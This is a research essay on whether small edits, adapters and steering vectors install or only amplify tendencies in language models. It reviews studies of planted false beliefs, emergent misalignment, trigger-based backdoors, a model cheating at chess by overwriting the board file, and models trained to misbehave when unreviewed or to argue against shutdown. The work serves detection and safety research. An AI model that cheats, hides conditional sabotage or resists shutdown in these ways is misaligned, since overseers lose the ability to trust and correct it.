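In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They counted a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

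The researchers compared three ways of implanting a false fact. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, applied to every clause of a detailed description of the fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

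One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models used it, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and document-trained models generally used the false temperature, but edited models mostly did not. AlphaEdit often implanted only one aspect of the story. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve the results.

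The three methods also differed in how well the false facts held up when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Prompted and edited models tended to abandon the false facts, while document-trained models usually kept all but the most implausible. Classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states also tended to label the document-trained facts as true. A stricter classifier, trained on implanted facts in a smaller model, could still pick out most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones.

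The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing, which needs a compact subject, relation and object, because a claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" does not fit that form well. Persistence is also a questionable sign of knowledge when the claim is false. A person might believe that cakes bake at 450°F and still change their mind after a good argument.

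The most important result for the latent-direction assumption comes from a side experiment with adapters of different ranks. After one pass through the documents, a rank-one adapter did much worse than the rank-64 adapter used in the main experiments, but after ten passes it also implanted the facts strongly. Low rank therefore does not by itself make an implanted belief shallow. The variety of the training data seems to matter more. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions as with varied documents, but much worse when it had to use the fact in other contexts. ROME's objective is narrower still, since it targets one object after one sentence.

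### A shortcut can still be new

These failures support a weak form of the latent-direction assumption, that a small intervention cannot give a model a new fact it can use as freely as those it learned in pretraining. A model edited with ROME usually repeats the new fact when the prompt is reworded, but it often fails when the question is reversed or when it has to combine the fact with others. Closely related methods also fail on negation.

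The rank-one adapter is a problem even for the weak form of the claim. A defender can again object that such an adapter isn't really small, and add that it was trained on 200 million tokens of text (ten passes through 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each). But this changes the claim from one about rank to one about how much training an intervention needs before the model can use a fact widely. The revised claim doesn't rule out that a rank-one change in each matrix can hold the result of that training.

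Even a shallow edit contradicts the strong form of the claim, that a small intervention adds nothing new, because the choice of English came from the editor. Calling the link a shortcut describes how narrow it is but doesn't explain where it came from. If the link also runs through a dormant direction that the model never used for this purpose, it is even more of an addition.

Anyone who infers from a model's output that something was there before the intervention needs to rule out new shortcuts as well as new knowledge, since both can produce the output. A defender could reply that the assumption covers only what a model represents, and that a shortcut, being a link between two tokens, represents nothing. But the assumption would then lose the part that makes it useful as evidence, because it would no longer exclude new shortcuts as the source of the output.

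### Whether a model's own facts would pass

It is unfair to conclude that edited models lack knowledge from tests that unedited models fail too. On two of the tests, there is evidence that models do better with facts they learned in training than with edited ones. Before editing, Nishi and colleagues' small transformer could infer the reverse of facts it had seen in only one direction and could combine relations. In unedited GPT-J, the intermediate answer displaced the final one in about 3% of the two-step questions that the model could otherwise answer, compared with 30% after a ROME edit at layer 5.

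But the small transformer learned from data that tied every fact to many others, and an obscure fact in a real model's training data may not have such ties. A transformer processes text from left to right, so what a person considers one fact may be two for the model, one in each direction. If pretraining taught it only one direction, the fact would fail the reverse test just as an edit does. Pretrained facts can also have the timing problem, since a model that identifies the subject late can't retrieve a fact stored only in early layers. Pretraining may have the advantage, though, of storing a common fact in several places.

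It would be simple and useful to compare how edited and unedited models handle negation. If an unedited model often continued "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", ignoring "not" would be a general weakness of such models, and the edited fact would behave like an ordinary one. The negative edits would still be hard to excuse, because they turned a true statement into its opposite.

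An edited fact also conflicts with other things the model knows, whereas a fact from pretraining usually agrees with related facts. Darrieux's nationality and films, for example, still point to French. It is also not always clear what a consistent model should conclude from an edit. Nishi and colleagues ask whether a model edited to transfer a basketball award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller should also believe that Jordan's team missed the finals.

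Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that prior plausibility matters even with thousands of supporting documents. The probability that the original model gave to a false fact explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it, on most measures. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

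## Installing a fact and installing a disposition

ROME installs a fact, which only has to change a model's answers about one subject. A developer who suspects a model of occasional sabotage is worried about a disposition, which has to affect answers about almost any subject. Neither the success of rank-one edits nor the shallowness of edited facts therefore settles whether an equally small change can install a disposition.

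### One subject or every input

For a rank-one update $u(v \cdot h)$ to install a fact, the multiplier $v \cdot h$ has to be close to zero except at the name of the subject. Suppose it is 1 at a fraction $p$ of all token positions and 0 at the others. Its average is then $p$, and so is the average of its square. The constant part of the update therefore accounts for this share of its energy:

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[v \cdot h])^2}{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot h)^2]} = \frac{p^2}{p} = p.$$

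If a subject's name comes up at one position in a million, the constant part is a millionth of the update, so no steering vector could replace the edit. A steering vector would have nearly the same effect as the edit for a disposition that should affect 95% of positions, because the constant part is then 95% of the update. Real multipliers vary more gradually than in these examples, but the rank-one form of a broad disposition still approaches a constant vector.

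Installing a fact and installing a disposition call for nearly opposite choices of $v$. ROME uses $C^{-1}$ to turn $v$ away from directions in which ordinary inputs are large, while an update for a disposition can point $v$ along one of them. Adding a constant vector also doesn't depend on matching a key, so it avoids the problem edited facts have when a prompt describes the subject without naming it.

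A disposition depends more on the frozen layers than a fact does. The value that ROME writes only has to lead to "Rome", but a vector for flattery has to produce praise for a poem in one conversation and for a tax return in the next. The vector contains nothing about poems or tax returns, so the frozen layers have to determine the form that flattery takes each time.

A conditional disposition, such as sabotaging work only when nobody is checking, falls between these cases because it needs a trigger as well as a behaviour. A rank-one update could detect the trigger through $v$ if the hidden state encodes the relevant information linearly. With a constant vector, the frozen network would have to detect the trigger.

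### Moral judgements edited as facts

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, used ROME to edit moral judgements, which are closer to dispositions than the location of a tower is. They wrote the judgements in ROME's format, with an action as the subject, so an edit might change "cheating demonstrates dishonesty" to "cheating demonstrates resourcefulness". They made 1,200 such edits to GPT-2 XL, 300 for each of four ethical theories, then reworded either the verb ("cheating showcases") or the action ("bending the rules during an exam"). The table shows how often the new judgement was the model's top prediction.

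| Method | Edited sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME's edits mostly held when the prompt used a new verb, but not when it described the action in different words. Ripa and Davies explain that the reworded prompts no longer contain the subject used to compute the edit. Computing the edit from a more general action, such as keeping promises, barely helped, and the score for reworded actions was still only 0.30. Someone who had come to admire cheating would presumably also admire bending the rules in an exam, so ROME seems to have attached a word to a phrase without changing the model's moral outlook.

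Ripa and Davies also suggest that LoRA's better results could mean that models spread moral reasoning more widely across their parameters than they spread facts. The missing key explains the results more simply, since ROME has the same problem with facts.

Even a perfect edit would have changed only the model's statements about cheating. A language model can condemn cheating and still cheat as easily as a person can, because the two involve different outputs in different situations. None of these tests put the model in a situation where it could cheat.

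### Playing a villain and acting like one

A model that can write a convincing villain has the capacity to act the part. Whether it acts that way when nobody asked for a villain is a question about its tendency. Let $P(B \mid x)$ be the probability of behaviour $B$ after prompt $x$, and let $D(x)$ be how often $x$ comes up in ordinary use. Then

$$\text{capacity} = \max_{x} P(B \mid x), \qquad \text{tendency} = \sum_{x} D(x)\, P(B \mid x).$$

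The maximum should cover only plain requests, because an optimised prompt can make a model produce almost any text. $D$ should leave out requests to play a villain. Suppose a model writes like a swindler 95% of the time when asked to, and once in a million prompts otherwise. Its capacity is 0.95 and its tendency is 0.000001. An intervention could raise the tendency to 0.9 without changing the capacity.

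Any model trained on novels, court reports and internet arguments has learned enough to portray a villain. If that counted as a disposition to act like one, every large language model would have the disposition, and a developer would learn nothing from finding it in a particular model.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give an example of a representation without the matching behaviour. They looked for a "persona direction", the average difference between a model's hidden states on misaligned and aligned responses, in Qwen2.5-32B before it was trained to follow instructions. The direction already separated the two kinds of response with a score of 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But steering the model along it mostly made the text incoherent.

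They describe this as a gap between what the model represents and what it can express. The gap may be due more to the vector than to the model, since a LoRA adapter did make the same base model give coherent misaligned answers, though only 1.8% of the time. In any case, a capable language model can distinguish villainous text from ordinary text, and that ability is weak evidence about how the model itself would behave.

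### Broad misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Most of the evidence on small interventions and bad dispositions comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with undisclosed security flaws and found that they then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its responses. The usual test uses eight open-ended questions, and a language-model judge counts an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

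A single rank-one adapter on one feed-forward matrix was enough to produce the effect in Qwen2.5-14B. With nine rank-one adapters trained on bad medical advice, 11% of answers were misaligned, compared with 19% for rank-32 adapters on every matrix.

The nine multipliers carried some information about the input. A classifier given only these nine numbers could tell bad medical answers from good ones with 69% accuracy, and did slightly worse on other distinctions. Two of the adapters seemed specific to medical misalignment and six to misalignment generally. So the adapters did not act entirely as constant vectors, though their multipliers were far less selective than the key of a fact edit.

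Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter hardly learned to write insecure code but had the largest effect on unrelated answers. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights, misaligned answers fell to 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little room for a solution specific to insecure code, so training uses an existing persona that makes such code a little more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the specific solution without using the persona.

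This pattern doesn't always hold. With the same adapters, the 7B and 14B versions of the model gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time at every rank. On bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32B model produced misaligned answers 22% of the time. When other researchers trained adapters on single layers of a coding model from the same family, rank 32 generally had a stronger effect than rank 4. A small adapter can therefore produce a broad disposition, but not always more effectively than a large one.

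### Different vectors with similar effects

If training only finds a misalignment direction that the model already has, separate training runs should find roughly the same direction. To test this, the researchers who studied the 14B model computed a main misalignment direction by subtracting the average hidden state on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Yet the output vector of the single rank-one adapter had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with it at the same layer.

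Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014, so 0.04 is slightly above chance but very small. The two vectors still had something in common. Removing the main direction from the adapter's output vector reduced misalignment by 30%, and removing it from the whole hidden state at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. When the researchers steered with each vector separately, the changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42.

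They suspect that later layers turn different vectors into similar changes. This fits the view that the model already had a mechanism for producing misaligned text, and that training can reach it in several ways. But the similarity of 0.42 is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems, because the effects of any two vectors that lead to misaligned answers have to become similar by the time the model writes those answers.

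A better test is whether removing a direction computed from one fine-tune reduces misalignment in another. In the 14B model, removing a direction computed from the medical fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. But in Drake and Eberstadt's 32B medical model, the misalignment stayed when they removed a direction derived from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut it from 21% to 10%.

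They also compared directions from four kinds of harmful data, after correcting for the tendency of hidden states to share a few dominant directions. The directions from code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Misalignment seems to have a family of partly related directions, rather than a single one that all harmful training amplifies.

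### Vectors fitted to one example

*One shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too* describes four steering vectors trained on a 14B coding model, each to make the model write a single piece of malicious code after a single prompt. One snippet deletes every file on a server, and another opens a connection that lets an attacker control it. The author then asked the model the usual open-ended questions with the vectors applied and counted suspicious words in 100 answers to each question.

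When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model used a form of "surveil" in 2 to 27 answers and "suppress" in 3 to 19, depending on the vector. Without steering, it used neither word. One of the vectors also made the model include Hitler in 17 of its 100 dinner parties.

The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so the author added a second vector trained to prevent refusals. This second vector explains some of the results but not others. On a question about gender roles, the anti-refusal vector alone produced "nurturing" in 26 answers, about as many as with two of the harmful-code vectors, but it produced no mention of surveillance or suppression.

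One example cannot describe a world view, so the frozen model must have supplied most of the connection between deleting files and suppressing dissent. The author suggests that a vector for harmful code contains both general and specific information, and that only the general part makes sense in an answer to a question about ruling the world. As he increased the strength of one vector, words about hacking gradually replaced words about tyranny.

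The four vectors had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, well above chance. Their similarities were only 0.08 to 0.11 with a vector trained to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about fun. If the model had a single direction for being malicious, that vector would probably lie closer to the other four.

### Vectors taken from a whole fine-tune

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took their vectors from complete fine-tunes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure code, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference in hidden states at each layer:

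$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(x_i) \right),$$

where $T_i$ is the set of token positions in prompt $x_i$. They then added three times $s_\ell$ to the original model's hidden states. The model complied with harmful requests in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, whereas without steering it had refused nearly all of them. The overall rate was even higher than in the fine-tuned model, although in some categories the fine-tuned model did worse. Vectors from fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice also increased compliance.

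The steered model's harmful answers contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's. The comparison of facts and dispositions roughly predicts this, because averaging over prompts keeps whatever the fine-tune adds on every prompt, which would include a broad disposition, and tends to cancel what depends on the particular prompt.

The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, however, so they measure how readily a model complies more than its tendency to do harm unprompted. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened a model's refusals. A vector could therefore score highly by weakening refusals without making the model any more inclined to do harm. The questions about dinner parties and ruling the world are better evidence of a disposition, because the model has to introduce any harmful content itself.

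### A vector that makes a model cheat at chess

Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B more disposed to cheat at chess. The model played against a program it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the state of the board. Without steering, it tried to cheat in 10.9% of 64 games. With a single vector of 5,120 numbers added at one layer, it tried in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

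Every win required a successful cheat, so the model must have had the ability to cheat. A vector of 5,120 numbers could not plausibly have given it the ability to find and edit the right file, and the unsteered model already tried to cheat occasionally. The vector changed how often the model used this ability.

The way they found the vector supports this reading. They used no examples of cheating. At each of 11 steps, they tried 16 random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the vector, let the model play eight games with each, and moved the vector in the direction

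$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \bar r_i\, \epsilon_i,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward. The reward was higher for a win and for more serious attempts to cheat. If the model had never cheated under any of these changes, every reward would have been zero and the vector would not have moved. With a cheating rate of 10.9%, about 60% of the candidates would show at least one attempt in eight games even if the changes had no effect. With a rate of one in a million, the whole search of 1,408 games would almost certainly have found nothing, unless some of the random changes happened to raise the rate.

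Training on a written example doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, because gradient descent can raise the probability of a given text however low it is at first. The chess vector is therefore better evidence of an existing tendency than the harmful-code vectors are, although each is a single steering vector.

The evidence comes from only one environment, in which the model couldn't win honestly, and the vector might have made it reckless about chess without making it dishonest elsewhere. The study's controls with random vectors also don't settle whether strong steering in any direction would have increased cheating. The randomly steered models wrote number sequences, and Dubiński and colleagues measured cheating in other models trained on those sequences, not in the steered models themselves. The trained models cheated in at most 7.3% of games, compared with 58.3% for models trained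 on numbers from the cheating model.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Wang and colleagues created a backdoor in which a fixed vector made a model choose the risky option only after a trigger. This is a small version of the conditional disposition that worries the developer. Wang and colleagues tentatively explain how the frozen network could make the vector's effect depend on the trigger.

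The vector $s$ enters at the last token of the prompt. Attention from that token to an earlier token $j$ depends on a score, the dot product of a query vector from the last token with a key vector $k_j$ from the earlier one. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in ROME.) Leaving aside normalisation, the score becomes

$$(W_Q(h + s)) \cdot k_j = (W_Q h) \cdot k_j + (W_Q s) \cdot k_j,$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. The vector adds the same $W_Q s$ to the query every time, but its effect on the score depends on $k_j$. If $W_Q s$ matches the key of the trigger token, the model attends more to the trigger whenever the prompt contains one, and if the information it picks up there favours risk, it makes the risky choice. Without the trigger, no token has a matching key. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the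 original model. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

With the vector, the model chose correctly nearly 100% of the time on new prompts of the same kind as in training. It did worse than the original model on the test set, which measured whether the model could report that it had a backdoor rather than whether it made risky or safe choices. LoRA adapters failed this test too. The model had the conditional behaviour but couldn't describe it, so a developer would not discover the trigger by questioning the model.

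The trigger in this experiment may already have been connected with risk, and a defender of the latent-direction assumption could say that the vector strengthened that connection. Dubiński and colleagues used a more arbitrary rule, under which the model answers in French if the prompt mentions a female name and in English otherwise. In one experiment, they installed this rule in Qwen3.5-9B with a constant vector, again at the last token only, and had the steered model write 4.5 million number sequences. They then used the sequences to train a rank-one adapter on a second copy of the model.

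At the end of training, the second copy answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names, down from 17.0% slightly earlier, and never on prompts with male names or no names. It did about as well on names that had not appeared in the original training. Number sequences contain neither names nor French, so the rule must have come from the steered model, where a constant vector had put it.

The model already knew French and could tell female names from male ones. But it is very unlikely that it already tended to answer women in French, rather than women in German or men in French. In this respect, a conditional disposition resembles an entry in a lookup table. If a constant vector can link female names to French, there is no obvious reason why another couldn't link being unobserved to cutting corners, provided the hidden state represents both.

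### An amplified persona or a new tendency

These vectors may install tendencies that the models lacked, or they may amplify a persona that the models learned from the villains and fraudsters in their pretraining data.

Drake and Eberstadt make the best case for amplification. They took the persona direction from one fine-tuned checkpoint of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another checkpoint that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the second checkpoint never had the fine-tuning that produced the direction, so its response must come from something the two share.

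After fine-tuning, all the instruction-tuned versions moved back towards the base model by similar proportions, including those trained on secure code, which stayed aligned. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code also moved towards the persona. If misalignment came from fine-tuning merely wearing away the good behaviour that developers train into a model at the end, the misaligned models should have moved further back towards the base model than the others.

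*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* supplies related evidence from a larger model.

In this 2026 study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then steered the model with an honesty vector computed before the fine-tuning, and the share fell to between 21% and 24%. Fine-tuning had evidently left the model's representation of honesty in place.

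Pushing a model along the persona direction during training doesn't have the expected effect, which complicates the amplification reading. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensated by relying on the persona even more. Steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering along a random vector. The direction clearly matters to the medical result, but the tendency that training leaves in the weights is more than a shift along that direction.

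The two readings can be reconciled because they mostly concern different things. The evidence for amplification is that the model could already represent and write misaligned text, while the evidence for installation concerns how often it does so unasked. A vector can amplify a persona and install a tendency to express it at once. The tendency is what matters to the developer, since a persona that never appears in ordinary use does no damage.

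### What a base rate can settle

The most direct way to tell an amplified tendency from an installed one is to check whether the unmodified model shows the behaviour in ordinary use, without prompts that invite it. If it does, subtracting the vector should also make the behaviour rarer. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports such a case in a *Poser* model that Clymer and colleagues had trained to misbehave when unwatched. Each vector was trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4% of the cases where it had been benign, and subtracting it removed 83.4% of the harmful choices.

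Subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it, because subtraction can suppress only behaviour that is already there, whereas addition might have created harmful choices even in a harmless model. The test works only where a developer has already seen harmful behaviour to suppress.

It is also difficult to show that a behaviour was absent. A language model gives every token some probability, so every finite text, including a plan to sabotage the user's work, has a probability above zero. If any non-zero probability counted as an existing tendency, no intervention could install a new one.

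Measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain. If none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 270, at 95% confidence. A low rate above zero may be equally uninformative, because judges make mistakes and odd answers occur by chance. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, models trained on good medical advice still scored about 1% for misalignment.

A more useful comparison is how far the intervention had to move the model. Write $p$ for the rate before the intervention and $p'$ for the rate after it. The odds then change by a factor of

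$$\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}.$$

The chess vector raised cheating from 10.9% to at least 90.6%, multiplying the odds by at least about 79. Calling this amplification seems fair, because the model already cheated noticeably often. If the rate had started at one in a million, multiplying the odds by 79 would have raised it to only 0.008%. Reaching 90.6% from there would have required multiplying the odds by nearly ten million, and almost all of the resulting tendency would have come from the intervention.

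This scale has no natural point where amplifying ends and installing begins. The factor can at least separate clear cases, but it requires an estimate of $p$, which the developer doesn't have for rare misbehaviour.

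## What a successful small fine-tune shows about the model it was applied to

A developer who suspects a model of rare sabotage cannot easily measure how often it sabotages work in ordinary use. The developer can more easily measure how often a small fine-tune makes other models misbehave. That rate matters more than the size of the adapter when interpreting the same fine-tune's success on the suspect model.

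### Success as evidence

Let $T$ mean that the model had the tendency before the fine-tune, and $S$ that the fine-tune made it misbehave. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\neg T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \neg T)}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the fine-tune's success rate on models that have the tendency divided by its success rate on clean models, which don't have it. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that the model has the tendency (odds of 1 to 9), and the fine-tune succeeds on 90% of models that have it. If it also succeeds on 60% of clean models, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a success raises the probability to only about 14%. If it succeeds on 5% of clean models, the ratio is 18, and a success raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

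| Success rate on clean models | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |

The latent-direction assumption amounts to assuming that the success rate on clean models is zero, in which case one success would prove the tendency. Rank and parameter count matter only through their effect on the two success rates, and a small intervention can still have a high success rate on clean models. For example, Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors for 75 behaviours, and these worked in all 14 models. This rate isn't typical, because they had chosen behaviours that every model could learn. But for such a behaviour, a success would leave the developer's 10% unchanged.

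Establishing that the fine-tune rarely succeeds on clean models requires testing many of them. If it fails on all of 10 clean models, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a success on the suspect model would raise the probability only to 28%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 59 clean models with no successes.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

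Another approach is to look for behaviour that the training examples could not have taught. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, removes facts or only hides them. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and trained the model to unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Any knowledge it showed of the remaining facts must have been in the weights already.

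Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts from pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, then 88% of its score would be about 70%, which is 83% of the way from 25% to 80%.

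Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining on some facts doesn't teach the others. They invented names with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Even the highest accuracy they could get on the remaining birthdays, 31.2%, was close to guessing.

A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which would make them easier to remove. They also point out that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. In one test, they trained a model to hide only certain people's birthdays. Retraining raised its accuracy on those birthdays from 35% to 83%, so it can recover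 facts even when the hiding is fairly selective.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method does not extend to capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide a capability into parts that carry no information about each other. Dispositions have the same problem, since an example of sabotage in one task also carries information about how to behave in another.

The closest equivalent for a disposition would be a detail the examples leave open. Suppose the developer suspects that a model secretly favours one company. The developer could train it on examples of bias towards various invented companies and see which real company it then favours. If it consistently favoured an obscure one, the examples could not explain the choice. Favouring a famous company would be weaker evidence, because a model without the secret bias might also pick it.

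### Learning from eight examples

Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors on only eight examples. The vectors picked up traits such as talking like a pirate, but learned nothing about missing entries in a lookup table. The researchers also tested rank-8 LoRA adapters, as well as tasks called transformations, which are simple operations on the input, such as returning its last word. For traits and transformations, the results table shows the improvement on new inputs as a share of what the same method gained from 80 examples. For the lookup task, it shows the share of correct answers.

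| Target | Constant vectors | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 59% | 71% |
| Transformations | 68% | 66% |
| Lookup table, keys seen in training | 28% | 48% |
| Lookup table, other keys | 0.1% | 0% |

For traits and transformations, the model must have supplied most of what the eight examples left out. But a low score on this test does not show that the model lacks a capacity. With eight examples, the vectors kept 72% of the improvement on traits in Gemma-2-2B but only 30% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though both models could learn the traits from more examples.

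The researchers then tested whether vectors trained on different examples had learned the same thing. For each behaviour, they trained three sets of vectors on separate groups of eight examples and averaged them. If the vectors mainly stored their examples, averaging should weaken them. On the traits, the average kept 59% of the full improvement, compared with 47% for a single set. Shrinking a single set to the length of the average raised its score only to 50%, so most of the benefit came from the direction the three sets shared. On the transformations, averaging made almost no difference (66% against 65%). On the lookup table, where each set was trained on different keys, the score fell from 10% to 7%.

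This is good evidence that the trait vectors did not simply memorise their examples. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the trait, because three groups of examples of a new rule would also share the rule. If a developer invented a rule, such as answering women in French, and trained three vectors on separate examples of it, the average of those vectors might well keep the rule too.

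Ordinary tests on new inputs have a similar weakness. The steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a random network beat a linear fit on unseen whole numbers, but its 48,000 training examples already gave a good deal of information about nearby inputs. Success on new inputs is informative about the original model only to the extent that the training examples don't determine the answers.

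If a model clearly generalises from a few examples, that shows it already had the capacity, but not that it would have used it. A developer worried about sabotage usually assumes the capacity is there and wants to know whether the model would use it.

### The amount of training and the strength of the push

A developer could also look at how much effort the fine-tune took. An installed behaviour might need more data or a stronger intervention than one the model already tended towards. Two possible measures of effort are Nordby's count of soft-prompt vectors and the number of training examples.

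A model can need a very large number of examples to learn a new function. Dubiński and colleagues needed 50,000 to predict the random network with an $R^2$ above 0.90, whereas eight examples produced more than half of a trait. But the number also depends on the adapter. Theirs changed only the attention matrices, and one that covered every linear layer did as well with 25,000 examples. A small number of examples is also poor evidence about a model's dispositions, because it takes very little information to select a new disposition from those the model can describe.

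The length of the vector is harder to interpret. Gröger and colleagues measured how far their trait vectors moved the hidden state from the states the unmodified model produced on other prompts. On their scale, 1 means the new state was as close to those ordinary states as they were to one another. At half strength, the vectors scored 1.04 and hardly produced the traits. At full strength, they scored 1.47. A random perpendicular vector of the same length scored 0.98, so length alone did not push the state out of the ordinary range.

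An unusual hidden state is not evidence that the vector added a behaviour to the model, even if the behaviour appears only outside the ordinary range. One of the traits was answering in French, which most of these models would do if a user asked. A prompt that asks for French could also produce hidden states unlike those of the comparison prompts.

Training can also make a model more responsive to vectors in general. At six stages of OLMo-2-7B's training, Gröger and colleagues tested 49 vectors for each of ten behaviours, spread across a plane through three vectors they had trained. The share that kept at least half of the best score averaged 17% at the end of the first stage of pretraining, 40% in the finished base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Nobody had deliberately trained the ten behaviours into the model during that fine-tuning. A finished chat model might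 therefore respond more readily than its base model to a vector for misbehaviour simply because it responds more readily to vectors in general.

### The same fine-tune on clean models

A clean model with similar training is a better control. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used such controls to study planted behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. For example, one copy stopped warning users about clear dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Each copy had a control trained on the same user prompts but always with good answers.

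Kane and colleagues could not distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from the controls by ordinary testing. They tried ten attacks, such as writing the opening words of a confession and letting the model continue, but the first group revealed its hidden behaviours no more often than the controls appeared to.

They then fine-tuned each pair on 450 examples that showed the hidden behaviour openly and didn't mention oversight, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls after 100 steps. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when they trained between 3% and 10%. Neither model learned anything when they trained too few parameters, and the control caught up when they trained too many.

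An intermediate size works best because a fine-tune that is too weak fails on both kinds of model and one that is too strong succeeds on both, which leaves the likelihood ratio near one. Clymer and colleagues' *Poser* had already found that a single adapter separated treacherous models from benign ones better than full fine-tuning. In both cases, the fine-tune can be capable of installing the behaviour, as long as it does so more slowly than it elicits behaviour the model already has.

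These fine-tunes were also far larger than a steering vector. A tenth of the rank-8 adapter that Gröger and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B would have about 920,000 parameters, and Kane and colleagues worked with models at least five times the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their results don't show how often a single steering vector or a rank-one update would succeed on clean models, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

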